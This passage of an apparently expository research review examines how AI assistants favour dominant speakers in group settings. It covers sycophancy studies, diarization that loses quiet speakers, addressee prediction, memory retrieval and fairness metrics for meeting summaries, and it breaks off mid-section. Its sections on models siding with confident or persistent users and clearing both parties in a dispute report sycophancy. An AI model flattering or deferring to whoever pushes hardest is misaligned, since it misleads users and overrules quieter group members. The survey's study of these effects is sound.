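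Whether "right?" reduces agreement compared with a neutral question depends on the model and the phrasing. For the question in the first row, "right?" raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 4 points and lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 28. Most other model families show a similar shift from older to newer releases. In four open training pipelines, agreement did not clearly differ between "right?" and "maybe?" before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterward, it differed by 10 to 28 points. The difference therefore seems to come from post-training, not from the human conversations that models learn from first.

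Newer models are still swayed by confident users. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh also cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy increased as users moved from questions to statements to expressions of conviction. A speaker who fishes for agreement may therefore do worse than one who hedges, while one who announces a decision does better than one who fishes or asks neutrally.

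Each of Parikh's prompts has one user and no opponent, and the decisions mostly belong to that user. It is reasonable to agree with someone who has settled on a name for their own cat. If Joel announced that he had settled on the hotel, he would be claiming a decision that belongs to the group or to Marta, who holds the budget. An assistant that responded to him the way models responded to the cat owner would be helping him overrule his colleagues. A test of this would need one member to write confidently and another to hedge, with the same arguments on each side.

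### Repeating "I do not agree"

Persistence can also be forceful, even if each message is polite. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) assigned models a side in debates on 100 topics and told them to defend it. After the model's first argument, the user sent the same message four times, disagreeing and asking for a reply but giving no reasons. The researchers recorded when the model first gave up its side (Turn of Flip) and how many times it changed sides (Number of Flip). A higher Turn of Flip and a lower Number of Flip mean more resistance.

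In these five-turn debates, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely gave in, with average Turn of Flip scores of 4.97, 4.67 and 4.47. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.44 and Qwen2.5-7B only 0.83. The Qwen model changed sides an average of 2.63 times per debate, so it often switched back. In a group, such an assistant's position would depend on when someone asked for a decision.

Models did worse when users kept defending a false belief with confident assertions and personal anecdotes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 2.92. These scores partly reflect failures to notice the false belief at the start, so they don't isolate the effect of pressure.

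The weaker models scored higher when Hong and colleagues asked them to reason as a third person named Andrew. Qwen2.5-7B's debate score rose from 0.83 to 4.02, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 2.44 to 4.56. A developer could similarly try telling a group assistant to reason as an outside mediator.

In these debates, one user argues against a model with an assigned position, whereas a group assistant has no side to defend and people other than Joel can answer him. The results are most relevant when the others have stopped replying and Joel keeps contesting a recommendation the assistant has already made.

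### When both sides are in the chat

Moral sycophancy is the tendency to tell both sides of a conflict that they are right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* measured it with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were at fault. In one example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. A second version gives the mother's side. The experimenters gave the two versions to a model in separate chats and counted its answers as morally sycophantic if it found the narrator not at fault both times.

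How often a model cleared both narrators depended on how people reached it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in 43.0% through the consumer app, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. A group assistant may therefore behave differently from the same model in a laboratory test. The models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, so the measure would wrongly count a model as sycophantic if it thought neither person had done much wrong.

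What happens in a shared chat depends on how the model treats two users at once. Let *m* be how strongly the merits favor Joel over Ines, and let *u* be the extra weight the model gives to whoever is asking, both in log-odds as in the earlier regression. The log-odds of siding with Joel are then

*m* + *u* in a private chat with Joel,

*m* − *u* in a private chat with Ines,

*m* + *u*<sub>Joel</sub> − *u*<sub>Ines</sub> in a shared chat.

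Suppose Ines has the better case, so *m* = −1, and *u* = 2. In private chats, the assistant sides with Joel 73% of the time and with Ines 95% of the time. If both get the full extra weight in the shared chat, the two weights cancel, and the assistant sides with Joel 27% of the time, as it would on the merits alone. But suppose the model treats the joined messages as coming from a single user and divides the extra weight by speaking share, 60% for Joel and 15% for Ines. Joel then gets 1.2 and Ines gets 0.3, and the assistant sides with Joel 48% of the time.

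So a model that is very sycophantic in private could be fair in a group or could favor the most talkative person, and we couldn't tell which from its private rate. If the extra weight cancels out, small effects of order, formatting or wording could decide close disputes. The assistant might also avoid taking a side. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes models that hedge on correct claims to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. If those people were in the chat, an assistant might hedge about whether the hotel has stairs just because Joel denies it.

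Ben Natan's bet experiment comes closer than these private chats to a dispute between two people, because both positions appear in one prompt. Claude and Mistral overcompensated for their usual sycophancy when agreeing with the user would explicitly harm the other person, so models don't always favor the user. But only one of the two people was the user, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model defers to each person when both are users.

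Language models have also mediated disputes between two real people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a buyer and a seller argued over matters such as a refund and apologies while a human or a language model mediated. The mediator could see both people's priorities. The research questions were whether models calmed disputes and found trade-offs better than novice human mediators did, and they did not cover whose side the models took. Experimenters could use the same setup to test for favoritism by having the buyer write most of the messages in some disputes and the seller in others, then comparing whose terms the mediator proposed.

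## Errors in identifying who spoke and who was addressed

An assistant can neglect a quiet person because of errors made before it considers what they said. A text chat records who sent each message. In a meeting room with one microphone, the assistant has to work out the words and the speakers from a single recording, then judge whom each remark addresses, whether to reply and what to remember. If one step drops a remark, later steps are unlikely to recover it.

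Suppose Marta, Joel and Ines discuss the workshop in person, with the assistant listening through a device on the table. While Joel describes the hotel, Ines says softly, "But there are stairs." Her remark lasts about a second, and Joel talks over it.

### Missing words

Speech recognition may miss a remark altogether. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested seven transcription systems on 129 office meetings, using one room microphone per meeting. About 30% of the speech overlapped. The systems left out 14% to 32% of the words, and 19% to 42% after the researchers added background noise.

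These figures don't show whose words went missing. Quiet speakers probably lose more words than loud ones because their voices stand out less from the background, but this is an inference. Many omissions are also harmless. When Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) transcribed meetings from headset microphones in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, many of the errors were missing fillers and small stumbles.

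A language model that reads the transcript can make up for some errors. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025), a review of two transcription contests, found that systems with error rates above 50% could lead to meeting summaries roughly as good as those from systems with about 11%. Joel mentions his hotel so often that the model could probably piece together his view from a bad transcript. But Ines mentioned the stairs only once, so if the recognizer missed that remark, the model would have nothing to rebuild it from.

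### Missing people

The next step is diarization, the automatic division of a recording by speaker. There is direct evidence that it misses people who say little. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Why Do Low-Activity Speakers Disappear in Speaker Diarization?*, ran a model called Nemotron-3 on 990 recordings and counted the speakers who were entirely absent from its output. In recordings with up to eight speakers, the model missed 181 of the 252 people who spoke for less than two seconds (72%), but only 4 of the 921 who spoke for a minute or more (0.4%). It missed at least one person in 31% of these recordings.

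Some of these "speakers" only laughed, coughed or sang, so the 72% may overstate how often the model loses people who were talking. Overlap was the most common problem, and 61% of the lost speakers overlapped with someone else for at least half of their speech. Ines's remark is short and overlapped, which is the kind of speech diarization is most likely to lose.

Nemotron-3 can also label only eight speakers, and it lost 35% of the people in recordings with nine or more. Yamaguchi reduced these losses by running the model again on two-minute pieces and linking the results. In the 58 large-group recordings used to test this method, the number of lost speakers fell from 228 to 101, but the number of labeled speakers who matched no real person rose from 5 to 50. None of the four methods he tried for overlapping speech worked well.

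*Beyond DER* (Samarakoon and Zhu, 2026) tested two other diarization models, which counted speakers well in groups of up to four but undercounted by about two in groups of eight. Training may cause part of the problem. Standard training scores a model on every short slice of audio, so someone who talks for 400 seconds supplies 40 times as many slices of active speech as someone who talks for 10, and the model learns mostly from people who talk a lot.

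Samarakoon and Zhu added a training term that averages errors within each speaker and then across speakers, so each speaker has equal weight however long they talk. In groups of five to eight, the model's speaker count was within one of the true number in 69.8% of recordings, up from 62.4%. The count was exactly right in only 33.6%, barely better than before. When they weighted the term by speaking time instead, exact counts fell to 28.2%.

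### An error rate that hides the loss

Developers usually judge these systems by the diarization error rate (DER). The *Third DIHARD Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020), the rules of a diarization contest, defines it as

DER = (false alarms + missed speech + speech credited to the wrong person) / total speech,

where every term is a length of time. A person who accounts for 2% of the speech can therefore add only about two points to the error rate by vanishing.

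The Jaccard error rate (JER) weights speakers equally. As *A Review of Speaker Diarization* (2021) explains, it calculates an error for each speaker and then averages them. After matching the system's labels to the real speakers,

speaker's error = 1 − (time in both the true and the credited speech) / (time in either).

Suppose Joel speaks for 400 seconds, Marta for 190 and Ines for 10, and nobody overlaps. The table compares two mistakes that each affect ten seconds of speech:

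| Mistake | Joel's error | Marta's error | Ines's error | DER | JER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System credits all of Ines's speech to Joel | 2.4% | 0% | 100% | 1.7% | 34.1% |
| System credits 10 seconds of Joel's speech to Marta | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

Diarization error rate (DER) is the same whether the model drops Ines entirely or loses a fortieth of Joel's speech. In one of Yamaguchi's real recordings, the model lost one of three speakers, yet DER was only 7.6%. It was 0.0% under a common, more lenient scoring rule that ignores overlapping speech and the quarter-second on either side of each boundary.

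A JER of 34% could mean that the system missed one speaker in three entirely or that it missed a third of everyone's speech, so an evaluator should also count the missing people. *The Conversational Short-phrase Speaker Diarization (CSSD) Task* (2022) proposes counting mistakes by utterance, which gives a short remark as much weight as a long one. But if Ines makes only two of the meeting's 100 remarks, losing both still has little effect on the total.

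Diarization errors can also make a conversation look more balanced than it was. With the true speaking times above, the adjusted Gini coefficient is 0.65. If the system attributes Ines's ten seconds to Joel, the transcript has only two speakers and the coefficient falls to 0.37. Any request she made counts as Joel's, and she no longer appears in the table of response ratios, where a zero would have revealed the problem. An evaluator should therefore list the group's members from the invitation or from who was in the room, not from the transcript.

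### Whom a remark addresses

Even when an assistant has the right words and names, it still has to recognize the addressee, the person a remark is meant for. Speakers often don't say whom they are addressing. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, studied five three-person discussions in Japanese and found that speakers explicitly addressed someone in 75 of 387 turns, or about 20%.

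GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to identify who was addressed in each turn from a hand-typed transcript of that turn and the five before it. It was right 80.9% of the time, but answering "nobody" every time would have scored 80.6%. Of the 75 turns addressed to someone, it named the right person in nine and answered "nobody" in 60. It recognized a direct question to a named person, but missed a remark whose addressee was clear from the speaker's gaze and a question about Nagoya meant for the person who had been about to recommend that city.

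An assistant that misidentifies who is being addressed can stay silent even when someone speaks clearly. If Ines asks whether the hotel has a lift and the assistant classifies her question as meant for Joel, it will wait for him to answer. If Joel keeps talking about the lunch menu, Ines gets no answer.

More recent models have done better on English meetings. Fukuda and colleagues used the AMI corpus, which contains recorded meetings in which four people play a design team. In two of the meetings, human observers identified the addressee 66.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.4%. The observers were not native English speakers, so native speakers might do better. The models also had the correct speaker labels, which a real assistant would have to get from diarization.

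### Guessing who speaks next

An assistant may also predict who will speak next so that it doesn't interrupt. On the same two meetings, the language model Qwen3-14B predicted the next speaker better than the human observers, though it saw only text. Hilgert and Niehues (2025), in *Next Speaker Prediction for Multi-Speaker Dialogue with Large Language Models*, also built a system that matched human performance.

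The models relied heavily on the earlier conversation. When Fukuda and colleagues removed it, Gemini's score for predicting the next speaker fell from 57.7 to 25.7 out of 100. In one example, Qwen3-14B's reasoning described participant A as leading the meeting and C as inactive, and the model predicted that A or B would speak next.

That forecast is sensible, but an assistant that used it to decide whom to wait for or turn to would pass over C for having been quiet, leaving C with even less of a record of speaking. Accuracy scores can encourage this. If Joel usually speaks after Marta or Ines, a model can be right most of the time by always predicting Joel, but it will never predict that Ines will reply to Marta. The human observers also found the next speaker somewhat harder to predict in minutes when participation was more even (a correlation of −0.39).

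One line of reasoning doesn't establish a bias, and neither study compares the models' errors with how much each person talked. The discussions that Inoue and colleagues used would be a poor test of this, since nobody took as much as 40% of the turns in any of them. Both studies also left out some of the utterances most at risk of error. Inoue and colleagues removed brief acknowledgments and similar utterances, and Fukuda and colleagues removed short utterances that fell entirely within someone else's speech. Both would probably have excluded Ines's remark about the stairs.

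### What the assistant remembers

An assistant that serves a group for months can't reread every message before each reply, so many assistants use a memory system that extracts facts from the conversation, stores them and looks up the relevant ones later. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems on synthetic workplace chats. Each question came from a particular member, because the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" may mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another.

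The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. A plain keyword search of the original messages scored 43.2%, better than the other four memory systems. The benchmark kept only questions that a baseline assistant had failed, so these scores don't measure how much of a group's conversation assistants forget overall. The comparison with keyword search does suggest, however, that memory systems often discard useful information when they turn messages into facts.

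Conversational agents designed for one user lose track of who said what, among other details. They typically treat a contradiction as an update that replaces the older statement. If Ines mentions a hotel's stairs and Joel then says the hotel is easy to get into, the agent could replace Ines's point with Joel's claim, much as it can replace a user's earlier request with a later one.

Frequent speakers may have a separate advantage when the assistant searches its memory. GroupMemBench attributed failures on 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system, to the search missing the message that held the answer. The benchmark compares types of question, not talkative and quiet members, but repetition could make talkative members' views easier to find. If a search has a 40% chance of finding any given message, it finds Ines's only remark about the stairs 40% of the time. If Joel has praised the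 hotel in four messages and the chances are independent, it finds at least one of them 87% of the time.

Storing each fact with the speaker it belongs to would keep the two views separate, but a speaker who had said something four times would still have an advantage. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) takes this approach to group chats by training the component that writes memories, while leaving search and answering unchanged.

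### The same voice in the next meeting

In spoken conversations, the assistant also has to recognize the same person from one meeting to the next. It can do this with a voiceprint, a numerical description of someone's voice. In most of the systems that Vispute and colleagues tested, an unfamiliar speaker got a voiceprint only if the recording contained enough usable audio. Otherwise the speaker stayed "unknown". Someone who says only a few words per meeting could therefore remain unknown for months, while the assistant builds up a history of more talkative participants' preferences. This is an inference from how the systems work, since the researchers didn't compare talkative and quiet people.

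The researchers found that systems often fail to keep a consistent identity for each speaker. The office meetings had 12 speakers in all, but the systems created between 14 and 75 identities for them, not counting unknown speakers. On recordings of dinner parties, ElevenLabs had an error rate of 44% when the researchers matched labels to people afresh in each five-minute piece, and 74% when each label had to refer to the same person throughout. This rate counts both wrong words and words credited to the wrong person and, like DER, gives more weight to people who say more.

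These errors don't always favor the dominant speaker. Because Joel talks more, the system has more chances to mistake him for someone new, so it might split his history among several identities.

Including overlapping speech captures more of what people say but can make it harder to identify who is speaking. Vispute and colleagues tested several ways of handling it in their system, ThyVoice, on 20 meetings. The error rate was 41% when they kept overlapping speech in the transcript but used only clean speech to identify people, and 68% when they used overlapping speech for identification too. A system should therefore ignore overlapping speech when it learns a voice, but that leaves little to learn from for a person like Ines, whose few remarks come while others are talking. Separating the voices first worked best, with an error rate of 33%, though the system still discarded any separated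 speech that it couldn't confidently match to a speaker.

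## Audits of meeting summaries and group statements

A summary can be unfair even when the transcript is accurate. In the workshop chat, every message arrived with its sender's name, but the assistant still left out Ines's point about the stairs. A colleague who reads only the summary can't tell that she objected, so an auditor has to check the summary against what each person said.

### Scoring a summary speaker by speaker

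Most automatic scores compare a summary with the whole source text, so they can miss the loss of one speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate this with a three-line debate. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. They scored four summaries of the debate with BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning:

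| Summary | Score for the whole summary | Average of the speakers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The whole-summary score ranks the version without Ringo well above an accurate paraphrase. Scoring speaker by speaker reverses that order.

To get the speaker-level scores, Cunningham and colleagues give a second language model the summary and one speaker's name. The model reconstructs that person's contribution using only the summary, and BERTScore compares the reconstruction with the original speech. For a debate with *n* speeches,

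average fidelity = (1/*n*) Σ BERTScore(speech *i*, reconstruction *i*).

If the summary omits Ringo, the second model has nothing from which to reconstruct his speech, and he scores 0. If it swaps John's and Paul's views, neither man's reconstruction matches what he said. This score, called speaker-level fidelity, has two parts. Recall measures how much of a speech the summary preserves, so it falls when the summary leaves someone out. Precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker matches the speech, so it falls when the summary includes claims the speaker didn't make.

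The method depends on the second model, Qwen3, finding everything the summary contains about a person. Three human annotators checked its extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. Cunningham and colleagues also repeated the reconstruction of 147 speeches with three other models, and the fidelity scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher. A low score therefore probably reflects a fault in the summary.

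### Speaking order in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 members of the European Parliament. They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models each summarized every debate in four ways from the English translation and in the same four ways from the original mix of languages, producing 2,000 summaries.

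The simplest method gave the model the whole debate and asked for a summary. To estimate the effect of speaking order, the researchers fitted the equation

ln[*μ* / (1 − *μ*)] = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*²,

where *μ* is the expected fidelity and *x* is the speech's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The squared term lets the curve dip in the middle. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. Halfway through the debate, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, which corresponds to a fidelity of 0.17.

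The table gives the same calculation for all five models. The last three columns are for a method that summarizes each speech separately, then combines the summaries.

| Model | Whole debate at once: start | Middle | End | Speech by speech: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
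| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When given the whole debate at once, the two Claude models represented early speakers best. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which are much smaller, favored the last speakers and left out many of those in the middle. If Ines spoke halfway through a long meeting, her position alone would put her at a disadvantage with four of the five models.

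The evidence on GPT-5 is inconsistent. Cunningham and colleagues say, when discussing their graph of the results, that it is the only model without a speaking-order bias. But their regression table shows a statistically significant coefficient of −0.841 for speaking later, and they later write that all the models show a strong bias. The coefficients imply a gentle decline from 0.50 to 0.40, with no significant dip in the middle. So GPT-5 seems to favor early speakers, but far less than Claude Sonnet 4 does. The choice of model also matters more than when someone speaks, since GPT-5 represented its worst-placed speakers better than Claude Haiku 4.5 represented its best-placed ones.

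Adding an instruction to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on any model's order bias. It also made GPT-5's summaries represent everyone worse. The coefficients imply that fidelity fell to 0.32 at the start of the debate and 0.24 at the end.

Changing the procedure worked better. In the speech-by-speech method, the model first fills in a form for each speech, listing the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposal and a few quotations. It then summarizes each field across all the speeches and merges those summaries into one text. This raised the expected fidelity of mid-debate speakers in all five models, but in the Claude models and GPT-5, a drop for early speakers offset part of the gain.

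Cunningham and colleagues conclude that summarizing in stages reduces order bias in every model. But when they skipped the intermediate step by theme and merged the individual forms directly, the bias got worse for Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Phi-4's expected fidelity for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while speakers in the middle stayed at 0.08. A developer who adopts the method without the step by theme could therefore get a more lopsided summary than before.

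*Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) supports the general approach of choosing content before writing. Its system extracts key points from several documents, uses an algorithm to pick a varied set, and then writes the summary. The system covered more of the source documents than the other methods tested and reduced position bias in Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, without making the summaries longer.

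Summaries of speeches in the Parliament treated speakers unequally by language and party as well as by speaking order. The models summarized speeches in languages with less written material online less faithfully, even when they worked from the official English translation. Some of that gap may come from the translations or from the scoring model, which also handles such languages less well. Most of the models represented left-of-center parties more fully than others. The difference was mainly in recall, so the summaries tended to omit the other parties' points rather than distort them.

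### How much people said

The Parliament study doesn't show whether long speeches get better treatment than short ones, because its regressions include no term for speech length. Adding one would raise a problem of interpretation. Suppose Joel makes ten points in a meeting and Ines makes two, and the summary includes four of his and one of hers. Joel gets 80% of the summary, but his recall, the share of his points that the summary includes, is 40%, compared with 50% for Ines. An auditor who reported only recall could conclude that the notetaker favors quiet people.

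The closest test of whether summaries favor those who speak most uses newspaper commentary instead of conversation. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, gave 11 models about ten passages on a political controversy, half from the left and half from the right, and asked for a summary of each side. The summaries drew more on longer passages. A passage's position and its use of emotionally arousing words also affected how much the models drew on it. Length, position and emotional language roughly correspond to speaking most, speaking first and speaking forcefully in a conversation.

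The length result may not reflect bias, however, because a longer passage usually contains more information and a good summary should draw on it more. Deas and McKeown analyzed passages as the commentators wrote them, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of content, as a test that padded the same text could. They also tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

The speech-by-speech method might reduce any length effect as well as the order effect. It turns every speech into a short form with the same headings, so a ten-minute speech takes up little more room than a two-minute one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the Parliament study's data could be used to do so.

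### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

An auditor can also compare groups of texts instead of individual speakers. Under the traditional standard, proportional representation, a summary's content should match the mix of its sources, so if 60% of the messages are Joel's, 60% of the summary should come from them. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that sources repeat themselves. If most of Joel's messages praise the same lake view, one sentence can cover them all, and repeating the point to fill his quota would make the summary worse but no fairer.

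Their alternative, Equal Coverage, asks whether a sentence of the summary is equally likely to cover a text from any group. A program splits the summary into simple statements. A model trained to judge whether one text implies another then estimates the probability that each source supports each statement. If *p* is the average of these probabilities over all sources, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the average for group *k*, and there are *K* groups, then

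Equal Coverage = (1/*K*) Σ |*p* − *p<sub>k</sub>*|,

and a lower score is fairer. The measure can treat each person in the workshop chat as a group. Suppose a one-sentence summary covers six of Joel's 12 messages, two of Marta's five and none of Ines's three. The rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the overall rate is 8/20 = 0.4, and the score is (0.1 + 0 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.17. Joel's own gap looks small partly because he wrote most of the messages and so pulls the overall rate toward his. An auditor should therefore report each person's rate as well as the score.

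Equal Coverage does not measure who gets credit. If a summary mentions the stairs without naming anyone, it covers Ines's message, but a model could not reconstruct her contribution from it. Coverage is enough when the group only needs the information, but speaker-level fidelity matters when people will later ask who raised the problem.

A single unfair summary may be an accident, so Li and colleagues also define Coverage Parity for a whole collection. For every source, they calculate how far its coverage lies above or below the average for its own set. They then average these gaps within each group across the collection:

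Coverage Parity = (1/*K*) Σ |average gap for group *k*|.

A notetaker might cover the most talkative member too much in half of its meetings and too little, by the same amount, in the other half. Each summary would get a poor Equal Coverage score, but the gaps would cancel and Coverage Parity would be 0. If the notetaker covered that person too much every time, the gaps would add up. A test for systematic favoritism therefore needs Coverage Parity, with speakers grouped by how much they talk. Li and colleagues grouped their sources by sentiment or politics instead.

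Researchers tested 13 language models on product reviews, tweets and news articles. People who judged 25 review summaries agreed with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with proportional representation in eight, though the researchers had chosen only cases where the two measures disagreed. Gemma 2 27B scored best on Equal Coverage and Llama 2 70B on Coverage Parity, while Claude 3 Sonnet did best across both. Nearly every model consistently favored one side, but which side depended on the material. For example, all the models gave too much coverage to left-leaning tweets, while most gave too much to right-leaning news articles.

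The result most relevant to dominance is that, on the product reviews, most models gave the more common opinion more coverage than its share of the reviews would justify. When most reviews were negative, Gemma 2 27B covered each negative review 0.042 more than average and each positive one 0.076 less. When most were positive, both differences were close to zero and had the opposite signs. These figures are per review, so a model that treated every review alike would show no difference, however lopsided the set was.

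Someone like Joel could benefit from this if a model counts each of his messages as another vote for the hotel. But the reviews came from different customers, and eight people with the same complaint are better evidence than one person who complains eight times. The experiment doesn't show whether models can tell the two cases apart.

### Minority opinions in large groups

Summaries of public consultations also tilt toward the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarized written opinions from Americans. For two questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 participants each gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. A specially trained model scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

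Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. Most models also did worse at representing opinions that software identified as unusual in content, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. However, the scoring model is an imperfect judge, since its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's.

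The two methods picked out mostly different people. Many who felt they were in the minority had expressed fairly ordinary opinions in hesitant language, such as "I'm not sure." The researchers suggest that summaries miss such opinions because people state them less confidently or clearly. If they are right, forceful speakers have an advantage in summaries even when each person speaks only once. This explanation is still a conjecture, because the study didn't test it by rewriting the same opinion in a firmer tone.

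Unlike the Parliament study, this one reports no meaningful sensitivity to the order of the opinions, though its introduction lists order bias among the weaknesses it identifies. Differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. A parliamentary summary has to connect points to named speakers, while a consultation summary can merge hundreds of short, anonymous opinions into themes that are likely to recur throughout the input.

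### The Habermas Machine

Some systems write a statement that a group can endorse, rather than a record of who said what. The best known is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind researchers. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then critique the winning statement, and the machine repeats the process to revise it.

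In the original experiments, with groups of up to five, the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them. A lone dissenter in a group of five would therefore get 20% of the weight. After the critiques, the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. Tessler and colleagues don't establish why. Dissenters may have had more to object to in the first statement, so their critiques gave the machine more material for the revision.

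This extra weight is a fault if everyone should count equally, but not if an assistant should give extra help to people the group might otherwise ignore. Participants endorsed the revised statements more than the first ones, so the extra weight doesn't seem to have reduced the majority's support.

The design also removes most of the ways to dominate. Members never talk to each other, everyone writes once per round, and each person gets one predicted ballot however long their opinion is. A developer could do the same in a group chat by turning Joel's 12 messages into a single ranking of the venues before combining it with Marta's and Ines's. The results are weak evidence of how the machine would treat a free conversation, where one member can send many more messages than the others.

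Giving each person one vote is fair only if the machine predicts the votes accurately. Tessler and colleagues warn that the ranking model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who struggle to express their views, or who belong to groups that are rare in its training data. Someone who writes two vague lines could therefore have their full vote counted for the wrong draft. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings.

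The voting rule itself is a choice about fairness. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build a statement piece by piece while searching for the version that does best for its least satisfied member. Their method chooses the statement *X* with the largest value of

min<sub>*i*</sub> *U<sub>i</sub>*(*X*),

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is member *i*'s satisfaction. In the earlier venue example, the least satisfied person gets 0 points from the hotel (Ines) and 3 from the library (Joel), so the library wins. No amount of enthusiasm from Joel could change that, because only the unhappiest person's score counts. The same rule gives one stubborn member a near-veto over what everyone else wants.

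Blair and Larson report that their search produced statements that satisfied the worst-off member more than the Habermas Machine's did. They estimated each member's satisfaction from the probability that a language model representing that member would write the statement, so the comparison still needs to be confirmed with people.

### What evaluations of meeting summaries leave out

Tests of meeting notetakers mostly measure whether a summary is accurate and useful, and seldom whether it treats speakers equally. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), from the notetaker company Otter.ai, is a recent example. Its dataset contains 2,126 synthetic meetings from 160 invented organizations, with related emails, slides and documents. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the meetings from a detailed plan of who was working on what, so the researchers know exactly what each summary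 should contain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rates the summaries for faithfulness, under instructions to ignore speaker attribution and treat speakers' names as arbitrary labels. A summary that credited Ines's warning about the stairs to Joel could therefore still get full marks. Porada and colleagues exclude attribution from this rating because they score it separately, by checking whether the system gives a person the same name from one meeting to the next. This helps detect the identification errors described earlier, but it would miss a system that names everyone consistently and leaves Ines out of every summary.

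They also check whether the notetaker assigns tasks to the right people, which is closer to a test of fair treatment. In one meeting, Darren agreed to deliver a design document, but the system assigned the task to "Ryan", who wasn't there. A system built from OpenAI models scored 0.485 out of 1 for assigning tasks when it had only the audio, and 0.690 when it also had voice samples, staff names, emails and slides. Under a stricter scoring rule, the added context raised the score of a similar system built from Gemini models from 0.069 to 0.630. The published scores are averages over tasks, so they don't show whether the errors more often affect people who say little.

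Other evaluations have the same gap. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 36 papers on personalization and arrives at seven criteria for judging a summary written for a particular reader: factuality, completeness, relevance, fit with the reader's goals, order of priorities, fit with the reader's knowledge, and context. None requires the summary to cover each speaker. A summary tailored to Joel could meet all seven by concentrating on the hotel, which may be acceptable in his private notes but not in a record the whole group shares.

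*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) comes closer with an error category called "missed turn", for parts of a conversation that the summary ignores. An auditor could count each speaker's missed turns and compare people who talked a lot with people who talked little. However, the category is meant to detect whether a summary neglects particular positions in the conversation, not particular people.

A summarizer's design can also disadvantage hesitant speakers. Kirstein and colleagues' own system, FRAME, first extracts facts from the transcript, using a model instructed to discard filler such as "OK" and hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...". This can reduce noise, but people often phrase proposals this way, especially to a boss. If Marta says "It has to be the library" and Ines says "Maybe we should check for stairs," the filter could keep Marta's remark and discard Ines's before the system has judged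 the importance of either.

FRAME then scores the remaining facts for relevance and merges those that overlap, keeping the highest score in each cluster. Merging prevents a speaker who repeats a point from filling the summary with versions of it. But if the scores vary with wording, each repetition gives the point another chance at a high score.

### Phrasing remarks for the notetaker

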